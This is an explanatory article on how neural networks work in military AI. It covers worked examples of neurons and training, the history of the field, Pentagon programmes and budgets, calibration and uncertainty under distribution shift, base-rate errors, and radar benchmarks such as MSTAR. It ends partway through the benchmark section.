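# Neural networks in military AI: what they do well and where they are opaque

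## How neural networks work and how they came to dominate military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work military personnel would otherwise do by looking, reading or judging, such as finding vehicles in drone video, steering an aircraft, summarising intelligence reports or recommending targets. Most new military AI contains an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple weighted sums arranged in layers. To build a network that can tell a tank from a bus, programmers supply examples rather than write rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers are close to the right ones.

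The other way to build AI is to write knowledge as explicit facts and rules and have the computer apply logic to them. Researchers call this symbolic AI and the neural-network approach connectionist AI. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (Hagos and Rawat, 2024) traces both to the 1950s and 1960s. A person can usually read a rule and object to it, but nobody can do that with a few million weights. An army that buys a neural network therefore has to ask both how often its answers are right and whether anyone can tell why it gave a particular answer.

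### One neuron, worked by hand

The artificial neuron is small enough to compute on paper. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a simple function, the activation function. Hagos and Rawat give the general formula, which for three inputs comes to:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Here x stands for the inputs, w for the weights, b for the bias, f for the activation function and a for the output. One common activation function leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, an undated Swedish Defence Research Agency paper by Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues, uses this function as its example.

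Suppose a neuron has to help separate tanks from buses, and its three inputs, each between 0 and 1, are the heat at the rear of the object (0.9), the length of its outline (0.6) and the amount of glass (0.5). Let the weights be 2, 1 and −3, and the bias −0.5. Then the total is:

(2 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.6) + (−3 × 0.5) − 0.5 = 0.4

The total is positive, so the neuron outputs 0.4, a weak signal for "tank". With more glass, say 0.8, the total drops to −0.5 and the output is zero. The only information this neuron contains about glass is the number −3.

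Real image networks start from the brightness values of pixels rather than such tidy measurements, with one number for each grey pixel or three for each coloured one, as Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. The network has to compute anything like "amount of glass" from these values.

### Layers and training

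Networks need layers because a single neuron fails at some very simple tasks. For example, an air-defence console might need to raise an alarm when it receives either a radar echo or an identification reply, but not both. If either signal alone pushes a neuron's total above zero, both together push it higher still, so the neuron also raises the alarm when both arrive. Three neurons in two layers can do this task. In the first layer, one neuron adds the two signals (each 0 or 1), while another adds them, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative total with 0. The neuron in the second layer subtracts twice the second neuron's output from the first's. The result is 1 − 0 = 1 for one signal, 2 − 2 = 0 for both, and 0 for none.

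More layers allow more elaborate combinations. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the example of a deep network that represents a person in a picture by combining corners and contours. Older networks had one layer of neurons between input and output. Current ones can have hundreds, according to *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a primer from the defence-market research firm Forecast International. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers.

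The number of weights grows quickly. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 inputs, and if 1,000 neurons in the first layer each receive all of them, that layer has 10 million weights. No engineer could choose these by hand. Training sets them by repeatedly computing the network's answer for an example, measuring the error, and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

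Suppose the tank neuron goes through this loop once, and the object really was a tank. The right output is 1, so the neuron's 0.4 is too low by 0.6. A standard rule changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.25, the weights become 2.135, 1.09 and −2.925, and the bias becomes −0.35. The same picture now produces about 0.76. The rule also made glass count slightly less against a tank, which no engineer would have asked for. If the neuron then wrongly scores a bus as a tank, the rule will push that weight back, and over many thousands of pictures the weights settle where the total error is small. Nothing in the loop checks whether the resulting numbers make sense to a person.

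In a network with many layers, the hard part is working out how much a weight far from the output contributed to the error. The usual method, backpropagation, starts at the output and works backwards. It computes how much the error would change if each neuron in the last layer had a slightly different output, then uses those results to compute the same thing for the layer before, and so on back to the pixels.

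Training and use are separate phases. Engineers hold back some of their examples as a test set, measure the trained network's performance on it, then fix the weights and deploy the network. Stadelmann and colleagues know of no deployed system that keeps learning after deployment. A detector that misses a new type of vehicle will therefore keep missing it until someone collects pictures, retrains the network and sends out the new weights. Fixed weights suit armed forces in one respect, because testers can examine the same program that soldiers will use. SIPRI warned in 2017 that a system that kept learning in the field might pick up behaviour that nobody intended.

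### Networks for images, for text and for action

Most networks for images are convolutional. Their early layers consist of small filters, each a neuron that takes its inputs from a patch of a few pixels. The network applies each filter, with the same weights, at every position in the picture, so a filter that responds to a corner responds to it anywhere. Later layers combine the corners into outlines and the outlines into objects. The network is trained on pictures that people have labelled, which is called supervised learning, and its output is a label with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The pictures can also come from sensors other than cameras. Svenmarck and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers put dummy mines, mine-like objects, other man-made objects and rocks on the seabed and sent an underwater vehicle over them with high-resolution sonar. A deep network detected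 the mine shapes more reliably than a traditional classifier, and with fewer false alarms. The researchers had placed the objects themselves, so the conditions differed from those of a minefield that an enemy has tried to hide.

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts a document into words or pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The network, which nearly always uses a design called the transformer, then computes how likely each possible next piece is. This stage of training needs no human labels, since the next word in the document is already the right answer. In an example from Forecast International, a model asked about the largest American defence contractors produces "RTX, Boeing, and Lockheed Martin" because those words are likely to follow such a question in the internet text it trained on. Developers then train the model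 further to answer as an assistant would, though it still works by predicting the next word. People in headquarters can ask such a model to summarise reports, answer questions or draft plans.

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error on tasks that have no list of right answers to learn from. In an air fight, for example, nobody can label the correct movement of the control stick for every instant. The network produces an action, the surrounding software returns a reward (a number that rises as the outcome gets closer to what the designers want), and training adjusts the weights towards actions that led to higher rewards. Early attempts are mostly terrible, so developers run them in a simulator, where crashes do no damage and thousands of fights can take place at once. The best-known product of the method is AlphaGo, which trained partly by playing against itself and in 2016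 beat the professional Lee Sedol in four of five games of the board game Go. Forecast International finds the single loss more instructive than the wins, because one unfamiliar move by Lee made AlphaGo's play collapse. Go is also easier to simulate than air combat, because a computer can reproduce the game exactly, while a simulated air fight contains only the surprises that its programmers thought of.

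### Two ways to identify a vehicle

Automatic target recognition, software that finds and names military objects in sensor data, illustrates the difference between written and learned knowledge well because engineers have built it both ways. The rule-based kind goes back to the 1970s. According to SIPRI, an engineer stores the signatures of known targets in a library, and the software checks whether sensor data match any of them. It identifies missiles by speed, radio emissions or both, submarines by sound, and tanks often by shape and height alone.

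A person writes the software's knowledge into a library file that another person can open. An invented entry might read: "If the hull is 6 to 8 metres long and the vehicle is less than 3 metres high, report a tank." An inspector can use the library to find every type of target the software can report and why it reported a particular one. The inspector can also see that this rule would mistake a bus-sized lorry with a low load for a tank. But SIPRI found that these systems handled only large, well-defined objects, and that false detections rose significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background.

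To build a learned identifier, people label pictures, the engineer picks the layers and the training procedure, and the training loop adjusts the weights. The engineer never writes a description of a tank. What the network has learned about tanks is spread across its weights, many of which it also uses to identify lorries and buses. As Nicholas Carroll puts it in a February 2026 article on The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, there is no line of code that reads "if X then do Y". An engineer can print out every weight and repeat every multiplication, but still can't tell from them whether the network responds to the turret, the tracks or the churned mud around them.

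A frozen image network does the same calculations every time and, rounding aside, gives the same answer to the same picture, but those calculations contain no reason that a person can read. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American policy group ARI, distinguishes neural networks from older software partly on the ground that they "are not deterministic algorithms". That is ordinarily wrong for a frozen image network. Language models do vary from one run to the next, mainly because operators usually have the software draw the next word at random from the likely ones.

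Rule-based systems can also be hard to interpret. Svenmarck and colleagues remark that even decision trees, which can be drawn as diagrams, may be uninterpretable on toy problems. A planner with tens of thousands of interacting rules may be harder to inspect than a library of twenty target types. Designers can also combine rules with neural networks, and Hagos and Rawat survey such hybrids for military use.

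### From the perceptron to language models

The US military funded the connectionist approach almost from the start. In July 1957 the Office of Naval Research began to support a project on machine perception that had already run for more than a year at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, according to an account in the journal *Research Trends* by Rosenblatt, the psychologist behind it. A year later he showed reporters his "perceptron" running on an IBM 704 computer, and the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The purpose-built machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, and stored its weights in dials. A blog history, *The machine that learned too early* (2026), describes how the hardware carried out the training loop, with small motors that turned the dials after a wrong answer and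 stayed still after a right one. It credits the Mark I with 99.8% accuracy at separating squares from circles, which are very clean targets. The machine had only one layer of adjustable weights, so it could not handle tasks like the two-signal alarm unless someone wired a suitable first layer by hand.

By the 1980s, enthusiasm had shifted to symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 with the ultimate aim of "generic software systems that will be substantially independent of particular applications". Forecast International judges that it failed because symbolic AI could not meet expectations. Hand-written knowledge worked within narrow limits, and adding more of it did not make the systems general. Critics in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had warned in 1984 that such software would act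 inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated, and people now make nearly the same complaint about neural networks.

Symbolic AI had one celebrated military success, a planner that US forces used for logistics in Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. Stadelmann and colleagues repeat the claim that within months the planner "paid back all of DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI". They take the claim from a 2002 article and give no financial accounts to support it, so it is better evidence of the planner's reputation than of its savings. Still, the planner was plausibly useful, because logistics data reach the computer already in symbols, as cargoes, ships, ports and dates. A drone camera produces noisy measurements, and Stadelmann and colleagues say symbolic systems got stuck on turning such measurements into clean logical descriptions.

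For a long time nobody could train deep networks properly. Svenmarck and colleagues write that this changed when researchers first trained networks one layer at a time, then found better starting weights and activation functions, and found that switching off neurons at random during training helped. Faster computers and larger collections of data accounted for much of the remaining progress. Stadelmann and colleagues write that practically every AI system that has made the news since 2012 uses neural networks.

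The armed forces adopted neural networks some years later, at first for intelligence analysis rather than in weapons. SIPRI reported in November 2017 that machine learning in weapon systems was still at the stage of experimental research, and it thought deployment unlikely in the near future. The obstacles were a shortage of training images, many of them classified, and the difficulty of predicting how a network would react to unfamiliar data. These obstacles mattered less for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had started that April to apply machine learning to drone footage, because the network's output went to an intelligence analyst rather than a weapon. Language models entered military use in the same way. ARI cites press reports from early 2026 that US forces used Anthropic's model Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran.

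### Where neural networks dominate and where rules remain

Neural networks can fairly be called dominant in new military AI spending and programmes, but not in the weapons already in service.

Among programmes, Maven is the clearest example. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo making it a program of record, which gives it a protected line in multi-year budgets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that every US combatant command already had it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that by September Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. That count is imprecise, and it comes from an official whose own office was to take over oversight of Maven under Feinberg's memo.

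Budgets don't show clearly how much militaries spend on neural networks. The Pentagon's 2026 budget was the first with a separate line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion, or about 1.3% of the $1.01 trillion total. A Tom's Hardware headline links roughly $13.4 billion to Maven, but the article puts Maven's contract ceiling at $1.3 billion as of May 2025. Most of the AI and autonomy money is for vehicles, with $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft and $1.7 billion for maritime systems, compared with $1.2 billion for supporting AI software. The unmanned aircraft category includes both aircraft that carry neural networks and aircraft that simply fly between programmed points.

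The requests for 2027 are much larger. The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones in large numbers, up from $225 million the year before. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Senator Joni Ernst gave those figures at a hearing in May 2026 and said that the department was also joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions. The same ambiguity applies to the $55 billion. A smaller request, for $29.5 billion, is better evidence for neural networks in particular. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it would pay for secure data centres, AI supercomputers and graphics processors. Training and running large neural networks requires machines like these, while rule-based programs run on modest hardware.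 Congress can cut both requests.

Official strategy also favours adopting AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for this to happen at "wartime speed", and ARI sees a consistent push for it across two administrations.

There is less public evidence about China. Carroll notes China's declared aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use it in modernising its military. At the May hearing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, accused China of "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper network on the answers of a stronger one. He put the American lead at six to twelve months. If he is right, Chinese developers are also putting their effort into neural networks. But the hearing was about his own department's programmes, so he had reason to stress the threat. Neither his accusation nor the 2030 aim shows which Chinese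 systems in service use neural networks.

By contrast, the weapons that can already fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot use older technology. Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, and Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, run on "deterministic IF-THEN codes", according to a 2023 Breaking Defense article quoted by ARI. ARI places the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Harpy-class loitering munitions in the same generation. In 2017, SIPRI's dataset held 381 military systems with some autonomous function. At least 154 of them used autonomy for part of the targeting process, and their recognition software still compared sensor data with stored signatures. Most of the systems that reportedly navigated by themselves followed coordinates entered by an operator, and automatic take-off and landing followed fixed rules.

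These sources are three and nine years old, and upgrades may since have added neural networks to some of the systems they describe. Such upgrades also make the counting harder, because a budget analyst will list a whole drone under AI even if its neural network only searches video for vehicles. Fixed rules may still handle landing and flying to typed-in coordinates.

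## What the theory predicts: strengths, error rates and false confidence

Any program that identifies vehicles is a mathematical function that turns measurements into a label. Nobody can write this function by hand for raw images, because a tank behind a hedge at dusk produces quite different pixel values from the same tank at noon, and sensor noise slightly changes every value from one frame to the next. Training avoids this problem because it needs only examples and a family of functions flexible enough to fit them closely.

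### Why networks can fit almost anything

Neural networks are such a family, and a small construction shows why. Let three neurons receive the same number x, let f again be the activation function that turns negative totals into zero, and let a further neuron combine the three outputs like this:

f(x) − 2f(x − 1) + f(x − 2)

The result is zero until x passes 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1, then falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there, forming a triangular bump. More neurons add more bumps, which can be taller, narrower or upside down. With enough of them, the sum can follow any unbroken curve as closely as we like. The universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in the late 1980s, extends this to any number of inputs.

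The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it doesn't establish what the network will do outside the range of inputs it was meant to fit. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem by using a curve fitted through eleven slightly noisy measurements of a parabola. Where the measurements lie close together, the fitted curve nearly matches the true one, and small errors in the data do little harm. This is why networks cope well with noisy sensors when they have plenty of examples. In a wide gap between two measurements, no data constrain the curve, and a deep network could zigzag wildly.

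### Where a confidence score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each label, and a score can be any number. A formula called softmax turns the scores z into confidence scores p that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

Suppose a network gives a picture scores of 2 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives confidence scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling every weight and bias in the last layer changes the original scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence scores to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The network still answers "tank", but its confidence has risen by 20 percentage points for the same picture.

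The network's confidence is meaningful because of cross-entropy, the error measure that engineers normally use to train classifiers. For each training picture, it is minus the logarithm of the confidence that the network gave to the right label. Suppose 100 pictures are so blurred that they look identical, and 70 of them show tanks. The network has to give all 100 the same confidence in "tank". The average error is 0.76 if that confidence is 0.9, and 0.69 if it is 0.5. The lowest possible error, 0.61, comes at exactly 0.7, the true share of tanks. Training therefore pushes the output towards p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x.

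According to Stadelmann and colleagues, this works only with enough training data, a type of function that suits the problem, and new inputs that follow the same distribution as the training data. *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) proves that the true probabilities minimise the expected error, assuming the model can express them.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that real networks rarely satisfy that assumption. They give a counterexample with one measurement and two equally common classes, which could be lorries and tanks. The lorries are spread evenly over values from −3 to 1 and the tanks over values from −1 to 3. The right confidence in "tank" is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A single neuron with a smooth S-shaped output can't reproduce those steps. Even after perfect training,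 it is too confident just inside the edges of the middle range and not confident enough just outside them.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove that, roughly, a network's confidence scores are close to the true frequencies exactly when no simple adjustment of those scores would noticeably reduce the error on new data. Large networks trained on huge datasets plausibly meet this condition, since a few extra layers could make any such adjustment and training would already have found it. Earlier image networks had small training sets and nearly memorized them. Once such a network labels every training picture correctly, it can still reduce its training error by inflating the scores, as in the doubling example, even though this makes its confidence on new pictures less accurate. Błasiok and colleagues offer this explanation of the difference between old and new networks as a heuristic, not a theorem.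 If it is right, the confidence scores of a radar classifier trained on only a few thousand military images deserve more suspicion than those of a large commercial model.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

In explicit probabilistic reasoning, an analyst starts with the base rate, which is how common military vehicles are on the road in question, and updates it with each piece of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the odds that the vehicle is military by the number of times likelier the evidence is if the vehicle is military than if it isn't.

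A hypothetical detector scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Suppose 1% of 10,000 vehicles are military, and a detector raises an alarm for 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Only 90 of its 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. Yet the detector labels 95% of all vehicles correctly, and a program that never raised an alarm would label 99% correctly. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

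Whether it is acceptable for only 15% of alarms to be correct depends on how the alarms are used. An analyst who checks every alarm looks at 585 vehicles instead of 10,000 and misses ten targets, which may be a very good trade-off. A weapon that fired at every alarm would attack 495 vehicles that are not targets.

A second sensor with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 18 again and bring the figure to 77%, provided its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's. If both sensors react to the same boxy outline, the second alarm adds very little evidence. An analyst who works this way has to write down the base rate and the assumption of independence, so a colleague can challenge either.

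A network doesn't store base rates separately, because training blends them into the weights. Suppose half the pictures in the training set showed military vehicles. A confidence of 0.95 then means the evidence is 19 times as likely to come from a military vehicle as from another vehicle. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is military, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, which is a probability of about 16%. Engineers can make this correction themselves if they know the base rate on that road, but in a war they often won't know it.

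A classifier does Bayesian reasoning in a limited sense. On data like its training data, its output comes close to what Bayes' rule would give. It also combines many clues by adding weighted inputs, which is much like adding log odds. But its weights, unlike the analyst's figures, don't each stand for a distinct piece of evidence.

### How small error rates add up

Stadelmann and colleagues give an example from industrial inspection, where a network examines a large item in up to 30 separate image patches and gets 95% of the patches right. The chance that it gets all 30 right is 0.95³⁰, or 21.5%, so it makes at least one mistake on 78.5% of items with 30 patches. About one in five of these items has no mistakes, so their conclusion that users should expect a wrong overall result every time is overstated. To get nine items in ten entirely right, the network would need 99.65% accuracy on each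 patch.

The calculation assumes that one wrong patch makes the whole item wrong and that the mistakes are independent. The first assumption often holds in military work. If a targeting process has five steps that must all be right, and each is right 95% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 77% of the time.

Classifying the same object several times can also reduce errors. If errors in different frames were independent, a drone that filmed a vehicle in 30 frames and used the majority classification would almost never be wrong. But the errors are usually correlated, because every frame shows the same vehicle behind the same hedge in the same light. If a network mistakes a camouflaged bus for a tank in the first frame, it will probably do so in most of the others. Anyone who quotes a per-image accuracy for a whole mission therefore needs to state how the images are combined and how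 correlated their errors are.

### Calibration, and what happens on unfamiliar input

A network is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Among the answers it gives with confidence 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. If only seven in ten are, the network is overconfident by 0.2 at that level. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

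A well-calibrated network can still be useless. In the road example, a program that gave every vehicle a 1% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but would never identify a military one. Calibration is also measured as an average over many inputs, so a network can be overconfident about lorries and underconfident about tanks and still look well calibrated.

Under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data, a network's confidence is no longer a reliable guide to its accuracy. Cloud, a different sensor or a change of season can be enough to cause this, even with familiar kinds of object. The network still gives an answer because softmax always divides a total of exactly 1 among its labels. If the only labels are "tank", "lorry" and "bus", a picture of a haystack has to receive one of them. The confidence can still be high, because an unusual input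 can produce large scores as easily as small ones, and softmax depends only on the gaps between the scores.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured calibration on civil satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple final layer on top of each of 16 image encoders, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of features. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clean pictures, the average calibration error was below 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, while average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15. The models should have reported low confidence when cloud hid the ground completely, but nearly all of them were overconfident.

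Two findings by Lehmann and colleagues matter to anyone choosing a model for overhead imagery. First, calibration on clean pictures barely predicted calibration under cloud. At the middle grade of cloud, the two rankings of the 16 models had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Second, encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures were more overconfident under cloud than general-purpose ones, with errors of 0.40 and 0.24 respectively at that grade. The specialised encoders' features changed less as the picture got worse, which may have kept the final layer's confidence high. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since the features of one specialised encoder also changed little and it was the least overconfident of all.

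The same study also tested letting the network decline to answer when its confidence was low. Dropping the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the damage increased. A rule of engagement such as "act only above 0.9" would therefore give the least protection on badly damaged images, where commanders would need it most. These results come from artificially damaged civilian images, and the encoders' weights stayed fixed. Full retraining on the task might change the results.

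### What uncertainty methods achieve and cost

Engineers have several ways to make a network's confidence better match its accuracy. The simplest, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, T, before softmax. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that a T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, so the doubling example corresponds to a T of 0.5. Engineers choose T using held-out pictures, and the scaling never changes the winning label. It works well on familiar data but cannot correct for conditions missing from the held-out pictures. In the tests by Lehmann and colleagues, it left the specialised encoders' error under medium cloud at 0.40.

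#### Ensembles

Engineers build an ensemble by training several networks separately, from different random starting weights, and averaging their answers. If five networks give "tank" scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is only 0.58, and the spread is another sign that the answer is uncertain. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) measures the uncertainty of a five-network ensemble by adding up this spread over all the labels.

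Ovadia and colleagues published the best-known comparison of such methods in 2019. According to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), ensembles kept their calibration when the data changed, while adjustments such as temperature scaling fell short. The results from Lehmann and colleagues are less encouraging. For one encoder, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the calibration error by 0.026 under medium cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. The two findings are compatible, because this ensemble consisted of five final layers on one shared encoder. Its members received the same features, so their predictions had little room to differ. Five complete networks would be a fairer test, but they need roughly five times the computing power, which is hard to provide on a small drone.

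#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network uses Bayes' rule to learn a probability distribution over values for each weight, instead of a single value. The spread of the network's answers across those values measures how far the training data determine the answer. The exact calculation is infeasible for millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including continuing to switch off neurons at random when the network is in use and storing an explicit distribution for the weights.

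A compromise that takes less computation is to make only the last layer Bayesian. Lehmann and colleagues tried this with a Gaussian process, a model that yields a distribution over possible functions rather than a single one. It roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud, at similar accuracy. On clean images it tripled the error, from about 0.036 to 0.108, so an army that mostly flies in clear weather would get less reliable confidence estimates on most sorties. The first version they tried also gave unstable results for several encoders.

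#### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Another approach leaves the confidence score unchanged and adds a separate check on whether the input resembles the training data. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, tested such a check on radar images of ten types of military target.

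The researchers trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. For each new image, a detector took the 256 numbers in the network's last hidden layer and measured their distance to those of the nearest training image. It flagged the image if this distance was larger than for 99% of the reference images. They then compared the flags with the actual answers of four networks.

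The detector caught plainly absurd input, flagging every image of pure noise and every photograph of small household-type objects. It also flagged 48% to 92% of the original simulated images without added noise, although the networks labelled 91% to 99% of those correctly. With one network, an operator who discarded every flagged image would have lost 1,238 of 1,345 images, and the network had labelled about 92% of the discarded images correctly.

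On real radar images, the flags were more informative. One network was right on 76% of the unflagged images and 52% of the flagged ones, and the other three showed smaller gaps in the same direction. At a steeper viewing angle, however, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate of the four, though this test used only 114 images. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for whether a network can do its job. Such a detector makes sense for filtering out nonsense or prompting a second look, but it is much less suited to deciding alone which answers to trust, because the network often handles unfamiliar images well.

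### Are the errors inherent?

Stadelmann and colleagues think that methods such as ensembles, Bayesian networks and calibrated scores can't fix the underlying problem. In their account, a network learns from a finite set of examples which answer is statistically most plausible, and a plausible answer can be false. "Being error-free is not part of the methodology," they write. Users can't tell from a single output whether it is wrong. The methods also require computing power and expertise that many commercial systems lack. Stadelmann and colleagues conclude that a person who can check the result independently has to do so.

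In their hypothetical military case, a system ranks a site as a likely target because its activity closely matches that of hostile sites from earlier wars. Since the training data were collected, the same pattern has come to mean civilian logistics, so the system matches the pattern correctly but makes the wrong recommendation. They also describe how an anomaly detector that reacts to sharp departures from the norm may raise no alarm over a slow change in movements that would worry an experienced analyst.

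They add that these mistakes differ in kind from human ones, which makes them harder for a supervisor to anticipate. Their example is a language model's answer to a reworded riddle. The question stated outright that a surgeon was a boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, because that is the solution to the many versions of the riddle on the internet. The phrase "strange error", from Rathkopf and Heinrichs's *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023), fits such cases.

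A natural reply is that people also make mistakes, so commanders should compare measured error rates. If a detector misses 10% of vehicles and tired analysts miss 25%, it hardly matters that the detector's errors follow from its mathematics. Stadelmann and colleagues partly agree, granting that such systems may beat the human average on a given task. Other methods are inherently fallible too. A rule-based target library fails on vehicles it doesn't contain, and when two vehicles produce the same radar image, no method can tell them apart from that image alone.

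Their claim that an AI system will report any result with optimistic confidence is also too strong. The theory and the clean-picture results above show that networks can be well calibrated on familiar data, though the claim fits unfamiliar data much better.

A weakness of this reply is that an average depends on the inputs it was measured on. A test set gives a good estimate for similar data, but anything beyond that is extrapolation, as Stadelmann and colleagues stress. An average also doesn't show whether errors happen together. A thousand drones with identical weights may all misread the same new paint scheme on the same morning, while a thousand analysts would make different mistakes at different times.

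How much weight to give the average error rate therefore depends on the job. A navy that sorts sonar contacts in a harbour it surveys every week needs to know little more than the measured error rate. The average deserves less weight on a battlefield, where the enemy chooses some of the inputs and will look for ones the network gets wrong.

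## What benchmark tests show neural networks do well

Most published accuracy figures for recognition networks come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared set of labelled examples with a fixed scoring rule, so different laboratories can test their networks on the same pictures. Part of the set is held out for testing.

### Labels, splits and scores

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on where the labels came from. If researchers park the vehicles themselves and record where each one stands, the labels are as accurate as those records. For old sonar recordings, the label is often only an operator's opinion of what the object was. A test against such labels measures how often the network agrees with the operator, so it can't show that the network is better than the operator.

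Test scores also depend on how researchers divide the examples between training and testing. Two radar images of the same lorry from nearly the same direction are almost duplicates. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can score well by memorising. Testing it on a whole place or viewing angle left out of training is harder and more realistic.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. As the example of military vehicles on a road showed, it says little when targets are rare. Suppose a sonar test set has 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show a mine, and the detector reports a mine whenever its confidence passes a threshold:

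| Threshold | Mines found | False alarms | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 95 | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 30 | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 92% | 60% | 95.5% |

Precision is the share of reported mines that are real, and recall is the share of mines found. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 barely changes accuracy but increases the number of missed mines from 10 to 40.

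Researchers therefore often use measures that combine precision and recall. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 0.82 in the middle row, and it drops sharply if either precision or recall is low. Average precision is the average of the precision over all levels of recall as the threshold falls, so it doesn't depend on one threshold.

A detector that finds objects in a larger picture also draws a box around each one. The usual rule counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least half of the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels, a box that sits 3 pixels too far to the left passes, with 70 ÷ 130 = 0.54, but one that sits 4 pixels too far fails, with 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43. mAP50 is the average precision under this rule, averaged over all types of object. A stricter version, mAP75, requires an overlap of three-quarters.

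### MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR

The two best-known vehicle benchmarks in this field use synthetic aperture radar. The radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft and combines the echoes into one picture, about as detailed as one from a much longer antenna. It works at night and through cloud, but its pictures are grainy and labelling them takes expertise, so public collections of them have stayed small.

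MSTAR, a set of radar pictures released by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA in the 1990s, shows ten vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a self-propelled howitzer and a bulldozer. Each picture has one vehicle at its centre, and most of the public pictures come from one grassy location. In the standard test, networks train on pictures taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and then have to name vehicles seen at 15 degrees. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used 3,671 training pictures and 3,203 test pictures. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents its intended replacement.

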